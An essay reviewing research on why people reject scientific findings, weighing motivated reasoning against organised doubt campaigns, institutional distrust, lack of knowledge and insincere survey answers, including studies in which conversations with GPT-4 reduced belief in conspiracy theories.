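These effects are small, but the treatment took only a few minutes and often repeated things people had heard many times. The figures also come from answers people gave soon after reading, and *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight* states that its experiments don't show how long the improvement lasts. In Kim's experiment on the Affordable Care Act, most effects had disappeared after 80 days, and the effects of a single message about the climate may not last any longer.

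### Conversations with an AI model

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried tailoring the evidence to each person instead of giving everyone the same short message. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with GPT-4, a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the change was still there two months later.

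The two experiments showed effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, many times larger than those of the climate messages. This comparison somewhat overstates the conversations' advantage, because the researchers analysed only people who rated their theory at 50 or more out of 100. When everyone starts within a narrow range, a given change amounts to more standard deviations. Even so, the lasting change surprised researchers who thought that conspiracy believers were largely immune to evidence.

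Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then tried to find out why it worked. In their first experiment, 1,290 people had conversations that differed in one respect at a time:

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
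| The AI aimed to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| The AI used no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

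A friendly manner seemed to matter little. When the researchers told the model to inform people or to be brief, it dropped most of its attempts to build rapport, and belief fell at least as much as before. But the experiment could detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points or more. Telling the model to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including its references to sources and its precise claims, so it is unclear which of them had persuaded people.

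In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message written for the participant lowered it by 11.8 points, so a long discussion isn't needed to reduce belief, though it may help a little. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Boissin and others in which belief fell about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so special trust in machines doesn't explain the drop.

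The results fit poorly with the idea that people hold a belief to fit in with their friends. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement with the theory among people close to them, the conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated one did. That is smaller than the average effect of 13 points, but across the whole sample the researchers could not distinguish the influence of friends from chance.

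Many of these theories are also easy to give up. A man who thinks the Moon landing was a hoax loses little by changing his mind, whereas a mother who refused a vaccine may have to accept that she put her child in danger. The researchers' closest measure of such a stake was how important people said the theory was to their view of the world. Belief fell further than in the comparison group, by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important and by 14.7 points among the rest. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance or to a wish to keep the belief.

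Corrections may help people only with the claims they discuss. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI model made people believe misinformation less, but did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones on their own. People seem able to use facts they are given, but much less able to find them. This suggests that they are not simply refusing to reason, since a well-chosen fact would not help them if they were.

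### Methods aimed at the motive

If a wish keeps people from accepting evidence, it should be possible to change their minds by weakening the wish, without giving them more evidence. In principle, trying this would test motivated reasoning more directly than a correction does. Hornsey has urged communicators to do something similar in practice, by addressing the fears, interests and identities beneath a person's stated opinion.

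Self-affirmation is the oldest such method. Participants spend a few minutes writing about something they value, such as friendship or honesty, on the theory that people who feel secure in their worth are more willing to hear that they have been wrong. In an experiment published in 2000, Sherman, Nelson and Steele gave women an article linking caffeine to breast disease, much as Kunda had. Coffee drinkers accepted the article more readily if they had first affirmed a value. The writing exercise contained no information about caffeine, so it is unlikely to have worked by changing their prior beliefs.

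Affirmation has been less dependable with political beliefs. When Nyhan and Reifler compared it with showing people the facts in a graph, the graphs reduced false beliefs, but the evidence for affirmation was equivocal. *Threatened by science* (2026) examines a version in which the affirmation is part of the science communication itself. This is more practical because few people will do a writing exercise before they read the news.

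Another method is to match the argument to the audience's values. A message for conservatives might present limits on emissions as a way to protect the American way of life, so that accepting the science doesn't feel like giving in to the other side. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a replication that found limited and mixed support for this idea. The message may even have weakened left-wing participants' intentions to act. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* describes a related experiment by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

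Voelkel and colleagues had more success with such messages. The one about preserving the American way of life increased intentions to take political action by 3.7 points, more than any other. But the messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. If they had worked by removing a threat to conservatives, conservatives should have responded more.

Matched arguments may also persuade because people find them more credible. In *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, the message's perceived credibility explained part of the effect of moral arguments, especially among liberals. As in the geoengineering experiment, a matched argument may therefore succeed because readers trust its author, and its success would not show that their earlier doubts were motivated.

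Paying people for correct answers should make them care more about being accurate, and it often narrows partisan differences. But Nyhan points out that payment could do this in several ways. People might stop answering out of party loyalty and say what they already knew, or they might think harder or guess differently. On the best-known disputes, payment reduces false answers only modestly, which suggests that most people believe the answers they give.

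Kunda proposed that an unpleasant feeling sets off the search for a justification. If so, people who can tolerate the feeling should have less need to search. *New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) describes three studies in which Filip Kiil of Copenhagen Business School tested this idea on more than 4,100 Danish voters. In the first study, people were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim about immigration if it suited their politics. Those who said they usually accept unpleasant feelings without trying to escape them were no less biased than the others.

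In the second study, some participants first listened to a recording that taught them to notice discomfort and stop struggling against it. Everyone then read true statements, taken from the country's official statistics office, that contradicted their views. The recording made people more accepting of their feelings, but no more likely to believe the statements. In the third study, people who habitually rethink upsetting situations to feel better were slightly less biased, although they ought to be the most skilled at explaining bad news away.

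These results count against the idea that partisans reject facts mainly to avoid feeling bad, but not against other motives. On Williams's account, partisans reason like a press secretary who wants her party to win and would keep doing her job however calm she felt. Danish voters reading about immigration may also feel less discomfort than smokers reading about lung cancer, which would have left the recording little to relieve.

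### Why a change of mind does not rule out a motive

Costello and colleagues conclude that their findings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning. They are right about any version in which people ignore unwelcome evidence, but Kunda's theory is that people believe what they want only while they can justify it. The AI model asked people for their justifications and answered them one by one, which is how one would try to change a motivated reasoner's mind.

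Suppose the coffee drinker's only objection to the caffeine study is that it had eighty patients. A friend then shows her a study of 80,000 people with the same result. She finds nothing wrong with it, so she accepts that caffeine causes the disease, although she still wishes it did not. Someone with no stake who shared her worry about the small sample would change his mind too. Because the correction works on both, its success doesn't show which of them had a motive.

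The size of a change in belief is more informative than whether belief changed at all, but only if we know how large the change should have been. In the second AI experiment, average belief fell from 80.5% to 65.9% after the conversation. For a person at those averages, the odds in favour of the conspiracy theory fell from about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so she treated the whole conversation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1/2. If the correct ratio for the evidence against her theory was 1/100, her belief should have fallen to about 4%.

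A participant's wish to go on believing could account for the shortfall, but she might also have doubted the model's facts or remembered other evidence for the theory that the model never mentioned. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it. It is still unclear why the other 77% did not.

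## Rival explanations: distrust, organised doubt and lack of knowledge

People who reject a scientific finding have usually heard somebody dispute it. Most of the participants who discussed conspiracy theories with an AI model had not invented the theories themselves, and few people who doubt climate science have developed their own theory of the climate. According to the strong claim about motivated reasoning, they believe what they hear mainly because they want to. But they might instead have happened to hear misleading claims or trust unreliable sources. Or they might know too little about the subject, not think about it enough, or not believe what they tell researchers.

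### Organised doubt

"Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a memo in 1969. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the industry's campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), and the philosopher Levy draws on their account in *Bad Beliefs* (2022). By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer. The cigarette companies tried to convince the public that scientists were still arguing, rather than trying to refute the evidence. People who think the question is open have less reason to quit smoking or demand regulation. Fossil-fuel interests later used the same methods against climate science, often with the help of the same people.

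Much of this work did not require lying. Tobacco companies spent millions on university research, often sound, into other causes of cancer such as genetics and indoor pollution. The research drew attention away from cigarettes and gave the industry real experts who would testify for it. Opponents of climate science copied the appearance of official science by setting up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change. It published reports in the same format as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

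A campaign can mislead people even if it reports only honest studies. Suppose a chemical causes cancer and ten teams run small studies of it. Each study has a 70% chance of finding the danger if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. On average, seven studies will find the danger and three will miss it. Each miss is evidence that the chemical is safe, with a likelihood ratio of 30 to 95, or about 0.32, for danger against safety. If the campaign publicises only the three misses, a person who starts at even odds and hears of no other studies should end at about 1 to 32, a 3% chance that the chemical is dangerous, while someone who read all ten should be practically certain that it is.

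Small studies suit the campaign best, because a large one would rarely miss the danger. Levy describes a model by O'Connor and Weatherall in which policymakers become more and more confident of a false conclusion in this way, while the scientists converge on the truth. This can happen even if the policymakers hear from representatives of the scientific consensus. The audience can be misled without having a directional goal. Their only mistake is not allowing for the missing studies, and they may not know that any are missing.

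Bruni and Lefsrud (2026), in *Organized Science Denial*, bring together management scholars who think research has focused too much on individuals. In *The collective organization of science denial* (2025), an Open Access Government article about the book, the two editors write that corporations, advocacy groups, media and political campaigns can turn private doubts into public controversies. One case concerns *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that devastated olive groves in southern Italy. As the disease spread, people accused scientists of inventing or exaggerating it.

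A chapter of the book, *In the ‘Twilight Zone’*, distinguishes three kinds of attack: that the data are wrong or fake, that the scientists are dishonest, and that experts have no right to decide the question. All three often borrow from ordinary scientific criticism. An olive grower who hears that the researchers used a poor test cannot easily tell whether the speaker is a careful critic or a propagandist.

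Organised doubt is better than motivated reasoning at explaining changes over time, such as the widening gap between Democrats and Republicans over climate change. It also helps explain why disputes so often concern findings that would cost an industry money.

But company memos are better evidence of what the campaigners intended than of how many people they persuaded. Jylhä and colleagues agree that campaigns have confused the public for decades, and that news outlets added to the confusion by presenting misleading claims alongside well-supported findings to look balanced. They still say disinformation is "not a full explanation", partly because people process some messages more carefully than others and dismiss some they find threatening. Levy himself accepts that persuasion is difficult when people already hold firm views or can check a claim against their own experience. He thinks climate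 campaigns succeeded because the harm seemed distant and people were less careful about what they believed.

### Distrust and damaged institutions

People misled by a campaign have trusted the wrong source, and they may have good reasons for doing so. Contessa argues in *Science Denial* that the term "science denial" covers several different phenomena. He also contrasts two diagnoses. On the "post-truth" diagnosis, many people care little about the truth and believe what is convenient. On the "post-trust" diagnosis, which he prefers, many communities have lost trust in the institutions whose job is to find the truth, including science, government, universities and the press.

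One of Contessa's two arguments against the post-truth diagnosis is that if people really are in denial, their beliefs do less harm than critics fear. In his example, a smoker in denial thinks cigarettes are safe because he wants to smoke, and if somebody changed his mind he would probably find another excuse. The studies of smokers who quit and relapsed support part of this, since their beliefs about the danger seemed to follow their behaviour.

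The argument is weaker for beliefs that people pass on to others. A factory owner may doubt climate science only to excuse his own emissions, but his employees may believe him and vote accordingly. If Kunda is right that people need a justification, taking one away could also make some difference, because the next excuse may be less convincing.

His other argument is that many so-called deniers are not in denial. He imagines a working-class Republican who thinks climate change is a hoax because his favourite news channel, talk-show hosts, politicians and pastor have all told him so. He also imagines a mother who worries that vaccines cause autism. She has no obvious reason to want this to be true, since a safe vaccine would protect her child. A mother who had already refused the vaccine would have a reason to want it to be true, but that would not explain why she first became worried.

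Contessa thinks it is unfair to blame people for choosing bad sources. People can judge a friend's honesty from experience, but they have no comparable experience of an epidemiologist, so they rely on the sources their community respects. Whether those sources deserve respect is largely a matter of luck.

Communities can also have grounds for their suspicion. In the American opioid crisis, drug companies promoted powerful painkillers, medical experts vouched for them, regulators approved them without properly assessing the risks, and doctors prescribed them in growing quantities. Hundreds of thousands of people died. A critic could reply that one disaster is no reason to doubt the measles vaccine. Contessa answers that the opioid crisis justifies some mistrust, that people spreading disinformation can exploit it, and that the crisis was not the only failure. Scientists have also experimented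 unethically on racial minorities and treated gay people as ill.

Levy goes further and argues that people who reject well-established science typically reason well. He compares them to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered his map, which he read correctly and had no reason to suspect. Most of what anyone knows about the climate or vaccines comes from other people, so Levy thinks it is rational to rely on what he calls higher-order evidence. This is evidence about how far to trust a source or an argument, such as a speaker's qualifications, how many people agree with her, and whether she seems to share the listener's values.

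Signs that a source is trustworthy are useful only if they are hard to fake. Levy describes how drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Public exposure of the deception made real journals look less trustworthy too. Even honest institutions give misleading signals, because universities sometimes exaggerate their researchers' expertise to attract money and journals prefer to publish positive results.

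Levy includes himself among those who cannot judge the evidence directly. Judith Curry, a well-published climate scientist, disputes parts of the consensus in technical detail. Levy admits he lacks the skill to check her claims and probably finds the replies to her more convincing partly because they come from his own side. He thinks people on both sides do this, and that his side happens to defer to more reliable sources.

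Distrust explains some cases in which a motive is hard to find, such as the rural migrants in Shanghai who were more hesitant about vaccines than locals. In the 2016 analysis by Hornsey and colleagues, belief in climate change was also more strongly linked to trust in scientists than to political party.

However, general distrust of scientists is not common enough to explain all rejection of scientific evidence. In 2025 Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published a survey of 68 countries and found that most people in most of those countries trust scientists. Many people who reject a particular finding must therefore trust scientists on other subjects. Jylhä and colleagues describe a study of right-wing populists in Finland who dismissed climate research and the social sciences but approved of what they called "real sciences". Distrusting only the scientists whose findings are unwelcome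 looks more like motivated reasoning than a response to institutional failure.

This reply is not decisive. A fair reader can come to distrust one laboratory because it contradicts her, as in the example of the pesticide and the bees. Contessa is also concerned with distrust within particular communities, and with distrust of governments and the press as well as scientists, so a national average could hide much of what he describes. An American who trusts scientists may still refuse a vaccine because he thinks the regulator ignores them.

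Levy's theory has a different weakness. It could explain nearly every result that Kahan attributes to group identity if loyalty to people who share one's values always counts as a rational response to evidence. The tractor dealer who believes her neighbours about the climate would then be rational whether she believed them because they seemed reliable or because she wanted to belong. To tell these reasons apart, researchers need to see whether she changes her mind when she learns that her neighbours are unreliable. In the experiments on learning from political sources, people changed whom they relied on once they received good feedback, which favours Levy's account.

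### Lack of knowledge and reflection

The simplest deficit models poorly explained the results of the surveys on vaccines and climate change. But those surveys measured people's education and knowledge, and people may also be wrong about how much they know.

In 2022 Nicholas Light, Philip Fernbach and colleagues published studies of people who disagree with the scientific consensus on subjects such as genetically modified food and vaccination. They asked participants how well they understood an issue, and also tested their knowledge of science. The strongest opponents of the consensus tended to score lowest on the test but rate their own understanding highest.

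This could explain why information often fails to persuade such people, even if they have no wish to be right about any particular issue. Consider a man who thinks he understands genetic modification thoroughly, but believes that only modified tomatoes contain genes. He won't look up something he thinks he already knows, and if a biologist disagrees, he will conclude that the biologist is mistaken. A leaflet would have to show him that he had misunderstood the subject before it could teach him anything.

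Rejecting the consensus may also cause overconfidence. A person who disagrees with nearly every expert needs to think he understands the subject well, or his position will seem foolish even to him. He could then overrate his knowledge to protect his opinion, which would be motivated reasoning. Surveys that measure opinions and confidence at the same time can't show which came first.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand proposed another kind of deficit in a 2019 paper whose title begins *Lazy, not biased*. They showed participants true and false political headlines, some favourable to Democrats and some to Republicans, and asked how accurate each one was. Participants also took a test of the tendency to stop and think. In a typical question on such a test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. The answer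 that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Pennycook and Rand found that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people think past an intuitive wrong answer, were better at telling true headlines from false ones, including headlines that suited their politics. If people used their reasoning to defend their side, those with high scores should have been especially likely to believe false headlines that suited them. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news mainly because they do not think enough.

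The result counts against Kahan's theory that skilled reasoners are more biased, as do the failed replications of the skin-cream experiment. It is weaker evidence about why people reject science. Many false headlines are so implausible that a moment's thought exposes them, whereas the argument that the climate has always changed sounds reasonable and takes some knowledge to answer. People in the study also found headlines more believable when they suited their politics, so partisan bias still needs an explanation. Laziness is also a poor explanation for the views of a retired engineer who has spent ten years writing letters against climate science.

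### Insincere answers

Some apparent rejection of science may be a way of showing support for one's side, which political scientists call expressive responding. Levy gives an example from January 2017, when Donald Trump's administration falsely claimed that his inauguration crowd was the largest ever. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which had more people. Trump's crowd was plainly smaller, but 15% of Trump's voters chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of non-voters.

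It is hard to believe that so many Trump voters misjudged the photographs. Those with more education were more likely to give the false answer, presumably because they recognised the pictures and understood their political significance. When the researchers told everyone where the photographs came from, education no longer mattered.

Offering money for correct answers is a more general test. If a person says that unemployment rose under a president she dislikes, but gives the true figure when it would earn her a dollar, she probably knew it already. Levy reports that small payments reduced partisan bias from 12% to 6% in work by Markus Prior and colleagues. John Bullock and colleagues found that larger payments reduced it further. Adam Berinsky, who offered people a shorter survey if they answered correctly, found little or no insincerity.

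If payment made everyone answer sincerely, the figures from Prior and colleagues would mean that half the bias was insincere. The true share could be smaller, because some people may have thought harder for the money. It could also be larger. Levy points out that giving up a reward makes a display of loyalty more impressive, so the most committed partisans might stick to a false answer.

Paying people for correct answers reveals least about their beliefs on science when they distrust the researchers. A man who thinks climate change is a hoax knows which answer a university will mark as correct, and he can give it for the money without believing it, so his unpaid answer would be the sincere one.

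Levy does not think insincerity can explain climate denial. He notes that people who reject climate science often move between incompatible claims: the planet is not warming, it is warming naturally, or humans are responsible but stopping it would cost too much. They probably hold none of these claims firmly. But all three imply that climate change is not a problem we need to deal with, and Levy argues that such a belief best explains how these people vote, spend and invest.

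Levy's argument relies heavily on behaviour, which is an uncertain guide to belief. Many people who accept climate science also fly, drive and vote for candidates who do little about emissions. Levy infers disbelief from inaction because most people want their children to have a habitable planet, but a person may accept the science and leave the problem to others. His argument is stronger for vaccines. A mother who avoids having her child vaccinated, even when this is inconvenient and no one is watching, is probably not doing it to please a political party.

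### Sincere denial and the market for justifications

In *The Truth About Denial*, the philosopher Bardon (2020) argues that denial is sincere and has an emotional cause. He counts a person as in denial if she has little reason to believe what she says, has met good reasons to doubt it, and believes it only because of an emotional need. In wishful thinking, by contrast, a person has no solid evidence either way. A man who hopes that a colleague finds him attractive is thinking wishfully, and he is in denial only if he still believes it after learning that she is happily married and avoids him.

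Bardon accepts that people are ignorant. When Americans estimate how much of the federal budget goes on foreign aid, the median answer is 25%, but the true figure is less than 1%. He also accepts that powerful interests misinform the public. But he argues that lies need "fertile ground", and that false claims about climate science appeal to people who were already hostile to government.

His definition usefully requires researchers to show that the belief would disappear if the emotional need did. It does not establish that most people who reject science meet it. Contessa's Republican voter might fail two of the conditions. Everyone he trusts has told him that climate change is a hoax, so he has some reason to believe it, and he may have heard the scientific case only from commentators who mocked it.

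Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, explains how organised doubt and motivated reasoning could depend on each other. He builds on Kunda's point that people can believe what they want only if they can justify it. An alcoholic who wants to think he has no drinking problem must find his own excuses, because nobody else has an interest in that belief. But when millions of people want to believe the same thing, others can compete to supply justifications in exchange for money, attention or status. Williams calls this a rationalisation market.

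The coffee drinker had to notice for herself that the caffeine study had only eighty patients. In a country where coffee was a political cause, a columnist would soon have pointed this out, along with other objections, and she could have rejected the study without scientific skill or much effort. If most people get their objections from someone else, this may help explain why numerate people showed no more political bias than others in the larger experiments. However, those experiments used invented data that no columnist had discussed.

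The justifications offered in this market can be true. Newspapers with mostly Democratic readers give more space to scandals involving Republicans, and those with mostly Republican readers do the opposite. Both can do this while printing only accurate stories. A justification that readers recognise as false no longer persuades them, so producers do better by choosing facts selectively and attacking the credibility of their critics. The radio host Rush Limbaugh, for example, told his audience that government, academia, science and the media were the "Four Corners of Deceit".

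Williams offers several kinds of evidence that audiences drive this process:

- Gentzkow and Shapiro found that an American newspaper's political slant followed the politics of its readers. Once they allowed for this and for geography, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike than two chosen at random.
- Partisans will give up money to avoid hearing the other side's arguments.
- When fact-checkers convince partisans that a claim favouring their party is false, their support for the party does not fall, so the claim was probably not the reason for it.

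The evidence about newspapers is the strongest, but it shows only that readers want agreeable news. Williams acknowledges that people may also choose sources that agree with them because they think those sources are more accurate. That explanation fits less well when people pay to avoid an argument, though they might simply find the argument annoying. Williams also calls his article speculative and takes his examples from political media, so its account of science rejection is more a proposal than a finding.

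### Why a campaign persuades one group and not another

Democrats could hear the public campaign against climate science as easily as Republicans could, yet Republicans became more doubtful while Democrats became less so. Bardon would say that Republicans needed to believe the campaign's claims because they disliked regulation. Williams would add that this need gave broadcasters and politicians a reason to keep supplying the claims. On Contessa's and Levy's accounts, Republicans heard the claims from people they trusted, while Democrats heard that oil companies had paid for them.

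All of these explanations fit the split between the parties, but they differ in how well they fit some other facts. Republicans already disliked regulation in 2001, when far more of them accepted that human activity was causing global warming than do now, so that dislike alone can't explain their doubt. Williams can explain the change because he argues that growing hostility between the parties increased the demand for partisan justifications. Levy can also explain it if the sources that Republicans trusted changed their message.

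Young Republicans accept human-caused climate change far more often than older ones. This suggests that sources of information matter, since young people may well have heard different things at school and online. But young Republicans may also care less about regulation, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Jylhä and colleagues describe a German study that points the same way. In many countries, people with authoritarian attitudes are more likely to deny climate change. But in Germany, the tendency to submit to authority went with more concern for the environment, perhaps because parties across the political spectrum promoted environmental protection. If so, the same trait can make people more or less likely to accept the science, depending on what their leaders say.

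The best evidence for a motive comes from Campbell and Kay's experiment, in which Republicans accepted a forecast of warming more readily when they liked the proposed remedy. Because participants were randomly assigned, both groups had heard about as much from the climate campaign, so earlier messages can't easily explain the result. However, the remedy may have changed how much they trusted the author.

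Williams's idea of a market fits the audience in this case better than it fits the producers. Fossil-fuel companies stood to lose money from regulation, and would have paid to spread doubt about climate science whether or not the public wanted it. Demand is more useful for explaining why some broadcasters repeated the claims for decades, and why their listeners kept coming back.

Most smokers came to accept that smoking is dangerous, even though they had strongly wanted to believe that cigarettes were safe (the demand) and the industry had spent decades giving them reasons to (the supply). Doctors, health warnings and the deaths of other smokers made those reasons harder to believe, and no large political party made doubting that smoking causes lung cancer a sign of loyalty. Williams would say that the justifications were no longer believable, while Levy would say that smokers had no trusted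 source left that still offered them.

An experiment could separate these possibilities better than historical evidence can. Researchers could take an unfamiliar environmental problem and randomly vary both the remedy people read about and the source of a claim that the problem does not exist. They would have to measure trust in the source after people had read about the remedy, to check that the remedy had not changed it. If Levy is right, people who trust the source should find the claim about equally persuasive whether they like the remedy or hate it. If Williams is right, the claim should be most persuasive to people who hate the remedy, because they are looking for a reason to doubt that the problem exists.
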